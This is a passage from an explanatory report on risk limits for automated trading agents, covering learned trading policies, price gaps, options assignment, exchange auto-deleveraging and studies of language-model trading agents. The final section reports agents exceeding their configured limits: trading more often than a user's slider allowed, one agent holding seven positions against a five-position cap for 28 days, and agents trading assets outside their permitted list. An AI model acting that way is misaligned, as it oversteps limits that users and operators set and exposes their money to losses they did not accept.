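Cantelli's inequality avoids some of this noise because every episode contributes to the mean and standard deviation. But the result doesn't reflect losses that aren't in the data. Without its one bad day, the earlier example has 99 losses of exactly 1%, a standard deviation of zero and a CVaR of 1%. Cantelli's formula then puts the probability of losing 2% at zero. If days are independent, a loss with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring each day is absent from about 37% of 1,000-day histories.

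More data would reduce these errors if the market stayed the same, but it can't remove the error that arises when the market changes.

### When the market leaves the training data

Distribution shift can make a constraint meaningless, because the averages and probabilities it limits were estimated from the training market. High leverage leaves little room for error, because at a leverage of 5, a 20% price fall wipes out the account.

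Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *FineFT*, studied this problem in cryptocurrency futures at leverage of 5. They used data from the start of 2022 to the start of 2024, training on the first year, choosing settings on the next six months, and testing on the last six. Their example of a market shift is late 2022, when US interest rates were rising quickly. When they compressed about 300 market indicators into a single number, a cluster of states jumped from near −20 to around 20.

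FineFT trains several policies, each of which comes to specialize in a type of market, such as a steady rise or a sharp fall. It detects unfamiliar conditions with autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. They reconstruct data well if it resembles their training data, and badly otherwise. If at least one autoencoder reconstructs the recent market data well, the system uses the policy that best suits the market. If none does, the system switches to a cautious rule that opens no positions and closes an existing one if the trade's drawdown exceeds 5%.

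On bitcoin, the cautious rule was in control for most of the test. It was in control more often as the test moved further from the training data, which suggests a policy's training can go out of date within months. On another currency, BNB, the system closed a position in July 2023 when the market became unfamiliar, and avoided the fall that followed.

Qin and colleagues compared FineFT with 12 other strategies, 10 of which were learned. On BNB, 11 of the 12 lost between 50% and 83% in the six-month test. The table compares FineFT with the most profitable of the 12 in each market.

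| Market | FineFT: return | FineFT: maximum drawdown | Best rival: return | Best rival: maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB | 84% | 15% | 87% | 35% |
| Bitcoin (BTC) | 77% | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Polkadot (DOT) | 18% | 22% | 220% | 32% |
| Ether (ETH) | 39% | 17% | 49% | 48% |

FineFT had a smaller drawdown than the most profitable rival in every market, but on DOT it gave up most of the available profit. The paper claims that FineFT had the lowest risk in all four markets, but its own drawdown results contradict this. Another strategy, RAQR, had drawdowns of only 5% on DOT and 6% on ETH, although it lost money on both.

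The detector reduces losses but does not enforce a limit. Even FineFT's smallest drawdown, 15%, is three times the 5% limit of the example account. The cautious rule keeps any position that is already open until that trade has lost enough, and a fast market can move well past the 5% point before the position closes. The detector also uses only market indicators, so it misses the change if the indicators look familiar but prices have begun to respond to them differently.

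### Training on real crises

A developer can try to narrow the gap by training on a history that includes crises. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. An options market maker takes the other side of its clients' trades, which leaves it with positions that gain or lose value as the stock index moves. The standard protection is delta hedging, or holding just enough of the index to cancel the gains and losses from small moves.

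Each day, their policy chose to hold between −0.2 and 2 times the standard hedge. It was trained to improve the 95% CVaR of profit and loss over 40 trading days, using S&P 500 index and options data from 1996 to 2017, which includes the 2008 financial crisis. The researchers then tested five separately trained copies on data from January 2018 to August 2023, which includes the 2020 pandemic crash. The table gives the average loss in the worst 5% of test episodes, in the study's own units.

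| Market during the episode | Delta hedging | Trained policy | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile and falling | 201.9 | 184.0 | −8.9% |
| Calmer and falling | 67.6 | 64.6 | −4.4% |
| Calmer and rising | 50.9 | 54.7 | +7.4% |
| Volatile and rising | 122.5 | 134.6 | +9.9% |
| All | 80.2 | 77.7 | −3.1% |

The policy had learned to favour positions that gain when the index falls, which protected it in crashes but hurt it in rallies. Delta hedging would therefore have met a tail-loss limit of 130 in volatile rising markets, while the trained policy would have breached it, even though the trained policy had the lower tail loss overall.

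The 3.1% improvement is also uncertain. All the test episodes come from one stretch of history, and many of them overlap. When Chen and colleagues resampled the results in blocks of 63 trading days to allow for this, the 95% interval ran from 2.1 points worse than delta hedging to 8.1 points better. A policy trained on a more extreme part of the tail, the 99% VaR, improved that measure by only 0.4% on average, and at least one of its three training runs did worse than delta hedging.

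The source of the training data clearly affected what the policies learned. Many hedging policies train in a simulator that generates random prices with constant volatility, which produces no crashes or long crises. A policy trained this way had a tail loss 1.0% higher than delta hedging. It matched delta hedging only when the researchers set the simulator to the actual volatility of the test period, which nobody could have known in advance. Training in a simulator with changing volatility gave an improvement of 1.1%, compared with 3.3% for three matching runs trained on real history.

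So the policy learned something from real crises that it did not learn from the simulators, but the 22 years of data contain only a few crises. The researchers gave the policy just two inputs, the index level and the exposure of the client positions, partly to stop it from memorizing those crises.

### Training against worse markets

Robust training adds market conditions that the history does not contain. The policy no longer maximizes its reward in one market. It maximizes its reward in the worst market from a set that the developer defines:

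maximise over policies [ minimum over markets in the set of the expected reward ].

In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an opponent to create the worst market for a trading policy. They first built a generator that produces artificial prices from 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates. The opponent then altered the indicators to make the policy lose money, while the policy learned to trade in the resulting markets. They used the opponent only in training, to prepare the policy for accidental changes in the economy.

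Researchers tested the method on nine funds that track stock indices, commodities or currencies, using data from 2021 to 2024. It earned a higher annual return than ordinary reinforcement learning on all nine and had a smaller maximum drawdown on eight. On an industrial metals fund, drawdown fell from 33% to 11% and the annual return rose from 14% to 26%. The opponent itself seems to matter, because drawdown was larger on every fund when the researchers replaced it with random changes to the indicators.

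A cruder opponent, which added noise to the policy's observations instead of using a generator, produced a more cautious policy. On gold, the policy's drawdown was under 3%, compared with 13% for ordinary training, but its return fell from 5.4% a year to 1.4%. Such noise can create market conditions that could never occur, and a policy trained to withstand them earns less.

A policy trained on historical prices learns from data that its orders cannot affect. In live trading, a large purchase pushes the price up, so the later shares cost more. Standard robust training allows for a symmetric set of possible markets, including ones in which the policy's own purchase lowers the price. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (Ma and Huang, 2025) replaces this set with a narrower "elliptic" one, skewed in the direction a trade would push the price.

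The training data covered a year of prices up to May 2022, and the test data covered June to December 2022, with simulated price reactions. The table gives the annualized return, then the maximum drawdown.

| Asset | Ordinary training | Symmetric robust training | Elliptic robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 44.8%; 11.3% | −5.7%; 13.4% | 90.8%; 9.9% |
| Microsoft | −23.5%; 16.9% | −15.1%; 11.2% | 24.4%; 10.1% |
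| S&P 500 fund (SPY) | −15.5%; 11.9% | 1.1%; 6.4% | 19.4%; 5.8% |

On Meta, symmetric robust training turned a profit into a loss and still had the larger drawdown. The elliptic version did better on both measures for all three assets, though the test was small and covered only six months. On each asset, a simple momentum rule, which buys what has recently risen, had a smaller drawdown than any trained policy. On SPY, it also had a slightly better return for its volatility than the elliptic policy.

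### What caution costs

The effect of robust training on performance depends on how well the set of markets matches the changes that actually occur. A well-chosen set can improve both return and drawdown, as it did for the metals fund. A set that is too wide makes the policy give up profit for protection it doesn't need, and Ma and Huang acknowledge that no current method, including theirs, can rule this out. If the set is too narrow, the worst-case guarantee doesn't apply to the market the policy ends up trading in. The developer has to choose the set before knowing which of these errors is the larger risk.

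The results also suggest that training alone is far from enforcing a tight limit. The studies by Qin, by Ma and Huang, and by Xia and Zhang report dozens of test results for learned policies. Only two have a maximum drawdown below the example account's 5% limit: the noise-trained policy on gold, which earned 1.4% a year, and RAQR on DOT, which lost 4% in six months. None of the three studies trained its policies to meet a 5% limit, so a developer who trained for one might get closer. But the easiest way for a policy to reduce its drawdown is to trade very little, and a policy that learned to do this in one market may still take a large position in the next.

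## Exposure that grows without a new trade

The leveraged stock account exceeded its limit after the price fell 10%, but its agent could have sold some shares during the fall. An agent has less chance to respond if the price jumps, or if another trader or the exchange changes the agent's position.

### Price gaps and stop orders

Many agents protect a position with a stop order, which becomes a market order once the price reaches a trigger. A market order sells at the best price available, however low, so the loss depends on what buyers are offering once the trigger is reached. The sale price is close to the trigger when prices move in small steps, but can be far below it in a price gap, when the price jumps across a range with little or no trading in between.

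From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank stopped the euro from falling below 1.20 Swiss francs. It dropped this floor without warning at 9:30 a.m. UK time on 15 January 2015. In the Bank of England study *Gauging market dynamics using trade repository data*, Cielinska, Joseph and colleagues (2017) reconstructed that morning from trade records. The euro first traded below 1.20 after 47 seconds. Within two minutes the franc had risen by 11%, and at 9:49 a euro bought 0.85 francs. By about 10:10 the rate had recovered to around 1.05, where it stayed for most of the day.

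Suppose an agent with 24,000 francs of equity in its account bought €100,000 at 1.20 francs per euro and set a stop at 1.19. The planned loss was 1,000 francs.

| Rate at which the stop fills | Loss (francs) | Equity left (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19, the trigger | 1,000 | 23,000 |
| 1.08, after two minutes | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 1.05, after about 40 minutes | 15,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.85, the low | 35,000 | −11,000 |

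In the last case, the account owes its broker 11,000 francs even though the stop worked as designed.

A faster agent would have done better with a small position, but it would have found little to trade against with a large one. Cielinska and colleagues counted 268 trades in euro–franc forwards (agreements to exchange currencies at a later date) in the first five minutes, nearly 60 times the usual number, but most were small. Only three dealers appeared to be trading with clients in any volume during the first 20 minutes.

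A stop-limit order adds a minimum price. With a minimum of 1.18, the agent couldn't have sold at 0.85. But if the rate had fallen below 1.18 before the order filled, the agent would have kept the whole position, and at 1.05 it would still have been down 15,000 francs.

A VaR limit would not have helped much either. The franc ended the day 14% higher, a move of 23 standard deviations based on daily changes over the previous eight years. Under a normal distribution, 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, so a euro account that had sold francs up to its VaR limit lost about ten times that limit. The floor had also kept the measured standard deviation low, which made large positions look safer than they were.

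Accounts differ on how foreseeable this was. Cielinska and colleagues found almost no sign in their data that traders expected the change, and less than a month earlier the central bank's chairman had promised to enforce the floor. But a Bank for International Settlements paper, described in Fox Business' *Swiss Franc Shock of 2015 Came as No Surprise for Some*, found that markets already had doubts.

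Some gaps reverse so quickly that a stop does more harm than the gap. Allium Research's *A 24/7 Equity Perp on Hyperliquid Liquidated $59M in Minutes* (2026) describes a contract on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid that tracks the share price of SK Hynix, a Korean chipmaker. On 27 July 2026, the contract's price feed picked up a real trade from the first minute of a nearly empty pre-market session in Seoul. The feed dropped from $1,131.40 to $872.25 and had recovered to $1,144.80 about two minutes after the drop began.

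Hyperliquid uses a "mark price" to decide whether a position has enough collateral. The mark price fell by 18.4%, enough to wipe out the collateral of positions with leverage above about 5, and Hyperliquid liquidated 990 accounts. An unleveraged holder who did nothing was no worse off once the price recovered, but a stop order triggered by the mark price would have sold during the dip.

### A missing protective leg

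A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until an expiry date. The seller receives a payment, the premium, and has to buy the shares if the buyer uses that right. Sellers often limit their risk by combining two options, known as legs.

Wang and Saxena give the example of a bull put spread. The agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys one with a strike of $95, and receives $1 per share more than it pays. If the stock falls below $95, each further dollar lost on the first put comes back on the second. The most the position can lose is (100 − 95 − 1) × 100, or $400 per contract. Without the 95 put, the stock can fall to zero with nothing to offset the loss, and the maximum is (100 − 1) × 100, or $9,900. (An agent that never bought the 95 put would also have kept the money it cost, so its true maximum would be slightly lower.)

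| Stock price at expiry | Result with both puts | Result without the 95 put |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $90 | −$400 | −$900 |
| $50 | −$400 | −$4,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

If the stock finishes at $95 or above, both positions produce the same result. An agent could therefore trade for months with a fault that sometimes drops the second leg, without the fault showing in its profits at expiry.

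An agent that sends the two legs of a put spread as separate orders can accidentally end up with only one. For example, the order to sell the 100 put may fill first. If the stock then drops, the 95 put becomes more expensive, and there may be no seller at the price the agent offered. This is more likely in options than in stocks because options trading is spread over many strikes and expiry dates, which leaves few buyers and sellers for each contract.

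An order check that only counts contracts would not detect the problem. In the example account with $100,000 of equity, ten complete spreads can lose at most $4,000, but ten uncovered puts can lose up to $99,000. The equivalent mistake with call options, which give the right to buy shares, has no maximum loss because a stock price can rise without limit.

The agent can avoid the problem by sending both legs as one spread order, which the exchange fills together or not at all. If it has to trade them separately, it can buy the protective put first, so the most it can lose on an incomplete spread is the premium. When it closes the spread, selling the protective put first leaves the short put uncovered.

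### When an option becomes stock

A complete spread can also turn into a different position. Buyers of American-style options, the usual kind on US stocks, can exercise them on any trading day before expiry. When a buyer does, the clearing house randomly picks a brokerage firm with customers who sold that option, according to *Trading Options*, a guide from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator. The firm then picks one of those customers, at random or by its own procedure, and that customer has to buy or deliver the shares, which is called assignment.

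Traders exercise only about 7% of options, according to FINRA, but a single account can have all its sold options assigned. Schwab's *The Risks of Options Assignment* notes that early assignment of a put is more likely when its strike is far above the stock price and expiry is close.

Suppose the example account has $100,000 of equity, $150,000 of other stocks and ten of the bull put spreads. Its leverage is 1.5 if only stock counts. The stock in the spreads then falls to $94, and all ten sold puts are assigned, so the account has to pay $100,000 for 1,000 shares worth $94,000. It now holds $244,000 of stock and has at least $96,000 of equity, because the spreads can lose no more than $4,000. Leverage is about 2.5, well above the limit of 2, although the agent has sent no orders.

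The maximum loss has not changed, though, because the agent still owns the 95 puts, which let it sell the shares for $95 each. E*TRADE's *Understanding assignment risk in Level 3 and 4 options strategies* makes the same point about call spreads. But the protection isn't automatic. FINRA stresses that the account holder has to exercise the bought option or limit the risk another way.

An agent can increase its potential loss by responding only to the leverage breach. Suppose the stock falls further, to $90, and the agent sells the shares to reduce its leverage. It has lost $9 a share, after counting the $1 it received at the start. The 95 put is now worth at least $5, but if the agent keeps it and the stock recovers to above $95 by expiry, the put becomes worthless. The loss is then $900 per contract instead of $400. If the agent sells the put and keeps the shares, it can lose far more. The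 broker tastytrade's help page *Assignment vs. Exercise (Obligation vs. Right)* warns that closing the two parts in separate orders can raise the maximum loss.

Assignment can also follow a price move after the market has closed. In one of FINRA's examples, an investor has sold puts with a strike of $50 and bought puts with a strike of $55. On expiry day the stock closes at $56, so both look worthless. Bad news then sends the stock to $40 in evening trading, and the investor has to buy shares at $50. Exercising the $55 puts would gain $5 a share, before the cost of the spread, while letting them expire would leave a loss of $10 a share. An agent that deletes both options from its records at the close would let the $55 puts expire.

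Designers can rule out early assignment by limiting the agent to European-style options, which buyers can exercise only around expiry. In the US, these include options on the S&P 500 index but not options on SPY, a fund that tracks the index.

### A hedge that the exchange closes

Crypto exchanges can close a trader's profitable position to cover other traders' losses, a practice called auto-deleveraging. It mostly affects perpetual futures, contracts that track a price and never expire. Every long position, which gains when the price rises, has a matching short position, which gains when it falls.

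*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives an example of how an exchange can be left with a shortfall. A trader puts up $1,000 of collateral and takes a long position of $10,000. The exchange plans to liquidate it after a 9% fall, when $100 of collateral is left. If the price drops 12% in a single jump, the trader loses $1,200, which is $200 more than the collateral. According to OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help*, Hyperliquid has a backstop fund that takes over failing positions. If the fund isn't enough, the exchange closes positions on the other side of the market.

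The exchange ranks traders by their unrealized profit and leverage, and closes the positions of the highest-ranked traders first. Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging* defines leverage in this ranking as position size divided by account value. The formula does not count coins that the trader holds elsewhere. Chitra traces this kind of ranking to the exchange BitMEX in 2016, and estimates that exchanges using it handle well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures.

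The ranking is a problem for hedged traders, because a hedge becomes profitable when the position it protects loses value. Suppose an agent owns $100,000 of a coin and has a short position of the same size. The price falls by 40%. The coins are now worth $60,000 and the short position has gained $40,000, so the agent has lost nothing. Then the exchange closes the short position. The agent keeps the $40,000, but its net exposure has gone from zero to $60,000, and another 10% fall would cost it $6,000.

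### The crash of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, bitcoin and other large coins fell by roughly 10% to 20%, and several smaller ones lost more than half their value. Hyperliquid closed about $2.1 billion of positions through auto-deleveraging in 12 minutes, by Chitra's count. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) identifies three main waves, which began at 21:16:05, 21:16:56 and 21:17:06 UTC. An agent that lost a hedge in the first wave had only a minute before the largest wave began.

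*Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) examines an early round of closures on Hyperliquid in each of 18 markets. Hyperliquid needed to remove only about 10% of the total value of short positions, but it completely closed 12,333 of the 12,378 positions it reduced. Cutting every short position by the same percentage would have left each hedge about 90% intact.

The closing prices were often poor as well, because Hyperliquid used the previous mark price, which lagged behind the falling market. In 16 of the 18 markets, this price was above the latest trade, so traders had to buy back their short positions for more than the market price. The difference was up to 11%, or $6,600 on a $60,000 position.

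Replacing a lost hedge was difficult because many of the firms that usually offered to trade had withdrawn. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) reports that an average of 8.7 independent participants were effectively supplying liquidity for each token three hours before the peak of the crash, and 2.8 at the peak, when 73% of tokens had fewer than three.

BitMEX (2026) reported that auto-deleveraging on several exchanges disrupted strategies that rely on delta hedging. Professional trading firms responded by offering less liquidity. BitMEX competes with these exchanges, and its announcement gives no count of the hedged traders affected. Hyperliquid's records can't be used to count them either, because the records don't show what a trader holds elsewhere.

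Traders who lost a hedge did not always lose money. Campbell and colleagues cite an analysis of the same event which found that many of the closed short positions had been bought back near the market's low. A trader who still held the coins would have gained from the rebound, but this depended on which wave closed the hedge and on having enough collateral to wait. The law firm Seward & Kissel points out that losing one side of a hedged portfolio can lead to the liquidation of the rest. An agent with a limit on net exposure had breached it whether it made or lost money.

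Exchanges could choose rules that do less damage to hedges. Campbell and colleagues tested one that reduces positions in order of leverage but gives accounts credit for positions that offset each other. In the first wave, it removed 90% of the expected future shortfall that any allocation could have removed, compared with 33% for Hyperliquid's actual closures. The total expected shortfall was only about 1% lower, because no rule could have removed most of it. The method also can't give credit for hedges that the exchange can't see.

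### Limits on exposure after a shock

A designer can limit the account's present exposure, or what its exposure would be after a stated shock. For the second kind of limit, the highest starting leverage is M ÷ (1 + s × (M − 1)), where M is the limit and s is the fall in price. This is a rearrangement of the earlier formula for the price fall an account can absorb. With M at 2 and s at 10%, the highest starting leverage is about 1.82. The table shows the effect on returns in a calm year, assuming that stocks return 8% and borrowing costs 5%.

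| Price fall the account must withstand | Highest starting leverage | Return on equity in a calm year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 11.0% |
| 10% | 1.82 | 10.5% |
| 20% | 1.67 | 10.0% |
| 33% | 1.50 | 9.5% |

The cost is modest here, but it depends heavily on the limit. To keep drawdown within 5% after a 10% fall, the account can start with leverage of at most 0.5. At that leverage, it returns 6.5% in a calm year if its spare cash earns 5%.

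Present exposure is especially misleading for options. If the stock in the spread example trades at $105, an uncovered put with a $100 strike might respond to a small price move like 30 shares, but after a large fall it responds like 100 shares. A limit based on the loss if the stock halves by expiry would reveal the missing leg at once, because that loss is $4,650 for the uncovered put and $400 for the spread. Wang and Saxena recommend calculating the maximum loss before a trade, a check that few of the agents in their survey had.

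For a hedged account, the shock has to include losing the hedge. The agent with $100,000 of coins and a matching short position has no net exposure today, but it would have $60,000 after a 40% price fall and a forced closure of the short. If its limit in that scenario is $30,000, it can hold only half as large a position, which also halves its earnings from the strategy in a calm market.

A more cautious position can earn as much as a riskier one, or more, once the cost of forced closures is counted. *Optimal Hedge Ratio for Delta-Neutral Liquidity Provision under Liquidation Constraints* (2026) simulated a trader who earned rewards by supplying two crypto tokens to a market, and hedged by borrowing tokens against fixed collateral. When token prices rose, so did the value of the debt, and the lender could liquidate the position. This happened in 23% of 90-day simulations with a full hedge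 and in 1.4% with a 60% hedge, which left the trader exposed to some of the price risk. Because of the liquidations, hedging more than about 70% made both risk and return worse.

The protection also depends on the size of the shock the designer chose. An account that had to survive a 20% fall would have kept its leverage below 5, and would have had some equity left after the 18.4% drop in the SK Hynix contract. The same rule would have failed for a trader holding euros against the franc, since the euro fell by 29% at its low. A designer could not have inferred the size of that fall from the years of calm trading while the floor was in place, and would have had to estimate where the euro might trade without it.

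## How language-model agents handle limits in live trading

Developers of language-model agents can write a limit into the prompt, offer it as a user setting, or build it into the software that executes orders. Two large studies of agents in use seem to disagree about how well such limits work. Barton and colleagues recorded agents that kept the same leverage in calm and violent markets and sometimes lost all the collateral behind a position. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) studied four agents run by their own company, Hygentra, and found that 97.5% of losses stayed within amounts declared in advance.

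### Numbers that agents followed

Barton and colleagues studied two fleets that their own laboratory had built. In the first, 3,505 accounts used real money to trade 12 cryptocurrency tokens for 21 days in February and March 2026. The second traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid from June to August, with about 100 agents active at a time. Most of its accounts held $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices. In both fleets, users set five sliders from 1 to 5, including ones for risk tolerance and trading frequency, and could also describe a strategy in their own words.

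In the second fleet, each step on the risk slider raised leverage by 0.425 on average, so moving it from 1 to 5 added 1.7. When a user's text named a leverage, the agents followed it closely. The rank correlation between the named and actual leverage was 0.84, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. This correlation fits poorly with the paper's main conclusion that settings and software shape an agent's behaviour more than its written strategy does.

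Leverage here means the notional value of one position divided by the collateral set aside for it. A $5,000 position at leverage 5 requires $1,000 of collateral, which is the most it can lose. On a $10,000 account, that position adds only 0.5 to account-wide leverage.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Jackson Wang, 2026) tested risk rules in prompts under more controlled conditions. The agent, built on GPT-5.6 Luna, traded nine stocks and index funds in replays of three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and most of 2026. Wang added one rule at a time and ran each version twice per period. He paired each run with one that used the ordinary prompt and the same random seed, which gave six pairs per rule. The table shows the average differences in percentage points.

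| Rule added to the prompt | Share of account in stocks | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30% cash when the market is uncertain or "risk-off" | −30.3 | −9.4 |
| Sell any stock that falls 8% below its purchase price | −10.4 | −5.0 |
| At most 25% of the account in one stock | −7.6 | −3.0 |
| Prefer stocks above their 200-day average price | −3.8 | −2.3 |
| All four rules above | −28.1 | −8.0 |
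| Always at least 30% cash | −36.7 | −12.7 |
| Always at least 50% cash | −49.6 | −18.4 |

The first rule cut the share in stocks in all six pairs, and alone it cut the share about as much as all four rules together. The agent also seems to have kept more cash than the fixed 30% floor required. With the floor, its average share in stocks was 36.7 points lower than the ordinary agent's, which could be at most 100% because these accounts could not borrow. The agent with the floor therefore held at least 36.7% in cash on average.

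Wang measured average holdings, which can look acceptable despite many breaches, and did not count the breaches. The experiment therefore shows that a cash rule strongly changes the agent's behavior, but it does not show how often the agent breaks the rule.

The 30% floor raised the return by 11.9 points in 2022 but lowered it by 21.4 points in 2020, when the agent missed part of the rebound. Over all three periods, no rule changed the return measurably.

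In another experiment, Wang gave three models a margin account and told them they could hold positions worth up to twice their equity. None of them borrowed. Their long and short positions together reached at most 125% of equity, as a result of price moves between decisions. Under a 100% limit, that would have been a passive breach.

### When a setting and an instruction conflict

A user can set the frequency slider to its lowest level and then write a strategy that calls for constant trading. Barton and colleagues found that the two fleets handled this conflict differently. In the first, the text had some effect, but the slider still limited trading. Agents at the lowest level with such strategies traded in 3.95% of their decisions, against a comparison rate of 1.51%. In the second fleet, agents routinely followed the text over the slider and traded far more often than their setting allowed.

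The sliders in both fleets came from the same design, and users read them as commitments. In the second fleet, though, the frequency slider was effectively one more instruction for the model to weigh against the rest of the text. A user who sets a maximum loss on such a screen can't tell by looking whether the limit will block anything.

### Constant leverage in changing markets

Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions from the second fleet into six equal bands by how much hourly prices had varied over the previous day.

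| Volatility band | Standard deviation of hourly returns | Median leverage | Median position | Share liquidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5 | $3,500 | 0.7% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5 | $4,000 | 2.2% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5 | $5,140 | 3.9% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5 | $5,405 | 3.6% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.3% |

Volatility rose 5.7-fold from the calmest band to the most volatile, but median leverage did not change, and positions got larger. If returns followed a normal distribution, the median position would have a 99% one-hour value at risk of about $25 in the calmest band and about $204 in the most volatile, or eight times as much. A leverage limit of 5 would not have detected this increase in risk.

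Barton's agents did not violate their instructions, since a fixed leverage setting does not require less leverage in a volatile market. Wang's cash rule did require an adjustment. The prompt stated whether the market was uncertain, and the agent held much more cash as a result. Barton's agents might also have adjusted if their prompts had included a volatility figure and the leverage to use at each level of volatility.

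Of the 6,400 positions, 205 (3.2%) ended in liquidation, and these accounted for 74% of the gross loss. Agents that followed a momentum strategy with the frequency slider at 5 held 128 (62%) of the liquidated positions. These agents held only about 11% of all positions, so roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with just over 1% of the others. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had 411 positions and no liquidations.

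Barton and colleagues conclude that the risk came from choices users made at setup, not from bad decisions during trading. But users picked their own settings, and those who chose the maximum frequency may also have written more aggressive strategies, so a lower frequency might not have prevented their liquidations. There would also have been more liquidations with real money, because the simulation liquidated positions roughly twice as late as Hyperliquid does.

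The researchers also tried to make agents more careful with a prompt that required them to calculate and state how far the price was from liquidation before opening a position. Agents stated the distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, and they chose the same position sizes whether or not they stated it. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for those without.

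Barton and colleagues suggest that agents tend to state their distance to liquidation when they are about to make an aggressive trade. This is plausible, so the comparison doesn't show that stating the distance caused liquidations. The requirement to state it was also not a limit, because it set no minimum distance. An agent could report that a 3% move would wipe out its collateral and then open the position without breaking any rule.

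Barton and colleagues tested whether a small language model's internal activity could be used to predict liquidation. They gave the model the text the trading agent had seen, followed by the order the agent had written. Predictions made before the model read the order were no better than those based on 25 ordinary features of the trade, but predictions made afterward were slightly better. When each method flagged the riskiest 10% of orders, the small model caught 71 of the 205 liquidations and the ordinary features caught 57. About eight in nine of the small model's warnings were false. The researchers call the result provisional.

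### Stops that software carries out

Barton and colleagues calculated how the same 6,400 positions would have performed if each had carried a fixed stop at a 2% loss and a fixed target at a 4% gain from the start. The average return per position would have been 0.39 percentage points higher. About 60% of the improvement came from the 205 liquidated positions, because the stop would have closed them before their collateral ran out.

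Neither the pair of orders nor any other exit rule the researchers tried made the fleet profitable. The calculation also assumes that a stop fills at the current market price, which may not happen when the price gaps. Wider stops for the most volatile quarter of positions made results worse by about 0.7 points, although a designer might expect a volatile market to need them.

During one 48-hour period, agents in the second fleet opened 35 positions, 24 of which had no protective order because the software did not retry after a quota error. The fault resembles the missing put in an options spread. Barton and colleagues recommend sending the position and its protection as a single order, so that one can't exist without the other.

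Hygentra's agents had stops on every position by default. The language model chose the asset, direction, stop and target, and a separate program, the engine, opened and closed the positions. Naja and colleagues examined 2,627 positions that closed between February and August 2026. Of these, 483 involved real orders on Hyperliquid, and the rest were simulated at live prices.

The 97.5% figure is the share of the total gross loss that fell within the declared stops, and it can look better than a count of breaches would. Suppose 39 positions with a 1% stop lose exactly 1% each, and one more loses 2%. The total loss is 41%, of which 1% lies beyond the stop, so the score is 97.6% even though one position lost twice as much as its stop allowed.

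Between 23% and 51% of each agent's losing positions closed beyond their stops. Most of these overshoots were trivial, with a median of 0.015 percentage points. Ignoring overshoots of up to 0.05 points lowers the share to between 1.7% and 12.5%. Only 0.8% of losses were more than twice the declared amount. The stops mostly worked, but a strict loss limit set exactly at the stop would have been breached hundreds of times.

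Naja and colleagues also report that agents did not widen their stops after a loss. But a stop limits only how far the price can move against a position, so an agent that doubles its position while keeping a 1% stop doubles the money at risk. The records lacked a position size for about 89% of trades, so the study can't show whether the agents would have kept a limit on leverage, drawdown or dollar losses.

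A configuration change during a move to new infrastructure left the engine unable to carry out stops or targets from 13 to 25 August. Bitcoin rose 7.1% on 19 August and 7.3% on 21 August, during the weeks when Hygentra was placing real orders. Reconciliation processes closed 30 positions that the agents' own stops and targets would normally have closed. One agent's returns, summed over all its trades, were +9.9 percentage points with those 30 trades and −4.7 without them, so its overall profit came from a period when its stops and targets were not working.

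Once the engine was working again, it recorded overdue stops at their declared levels. If the market had already moved past those levels, the logged losses are too small, and the 97.5% figure is slightly too high.

A stop-loss that exists only in a prompt has a different weakness. It takes effect only when the model next makes a decision, and Wang's agent made one after every fifth trading day. A stock that fell 4% a day would be down 18% by the next decision, well past the 8% loss at which the agent was supposed to sell. This may be why the stop-loss reduced the worst five-day loss by only 2.3 points.

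### Limits on the number of positions and the choice of assets

Each Hygentra agent could hold at most five positions at once. Price moves can't increase the number of positions, so a breach of this limit must come from an order or an error in the count. Naja and colleagues checked 24 runs (separate deployments of the four agents), and 23 never exceeded five positions. In the other run, the agent reached seven positions and stayed above five for 28 days, from 19 February to 18 March.

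The researchers report the size and dates of this breach but not its cause. A working hard block would have prevented the sixth position, so this run either had no such block or had one that used a wrong count. The limit was in the prompt that configured each agent. This agent was the most profitable of the four, so a review of its returns would not have revealed the breach.

The limit of five positions applied to each run separately. From 9 May, every agent had a second run alongside the first, and 31% of the second run's positions had the same asset and direction as one already open in the first. If both runs shared an account, it could have held ten positions, including several doubled ones, without either run exceeding its limit.

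The agents were also supposed to trade only 12 listed assets, but the log contains 165 positions in two others, XRP and LTC, or about 6% of the total. Naja and colleagues list these among their data problems and leave them out of their five tests of rule-keeping. Yet a list of permitted assets is one of the easiest limits for software to enforce. The prediction-market agent in *Beyond Forecasting* has an order check that rejects any contract not on its list.

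In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days. Before each trade, software checked that the agent could pay for it and would have no more than 15% of the account in any one market. The agents could not borrow. The prompt also gave advice about position sizes and risk, but no software enforced it.

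*Beyond Forecasting* cites this experiment as evidence that models frequently ignore risk advice in prompts, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the models followed the advice. They do show a gap in the enforced limit, which was based on a position's purchase cost rather than its current value. If an agent spent $1,500 on contracts at 20 cents and the price rose to 60 cents, its position would be worth $4,500, or 35% of a $13,000 account, and no breach would be recorded.

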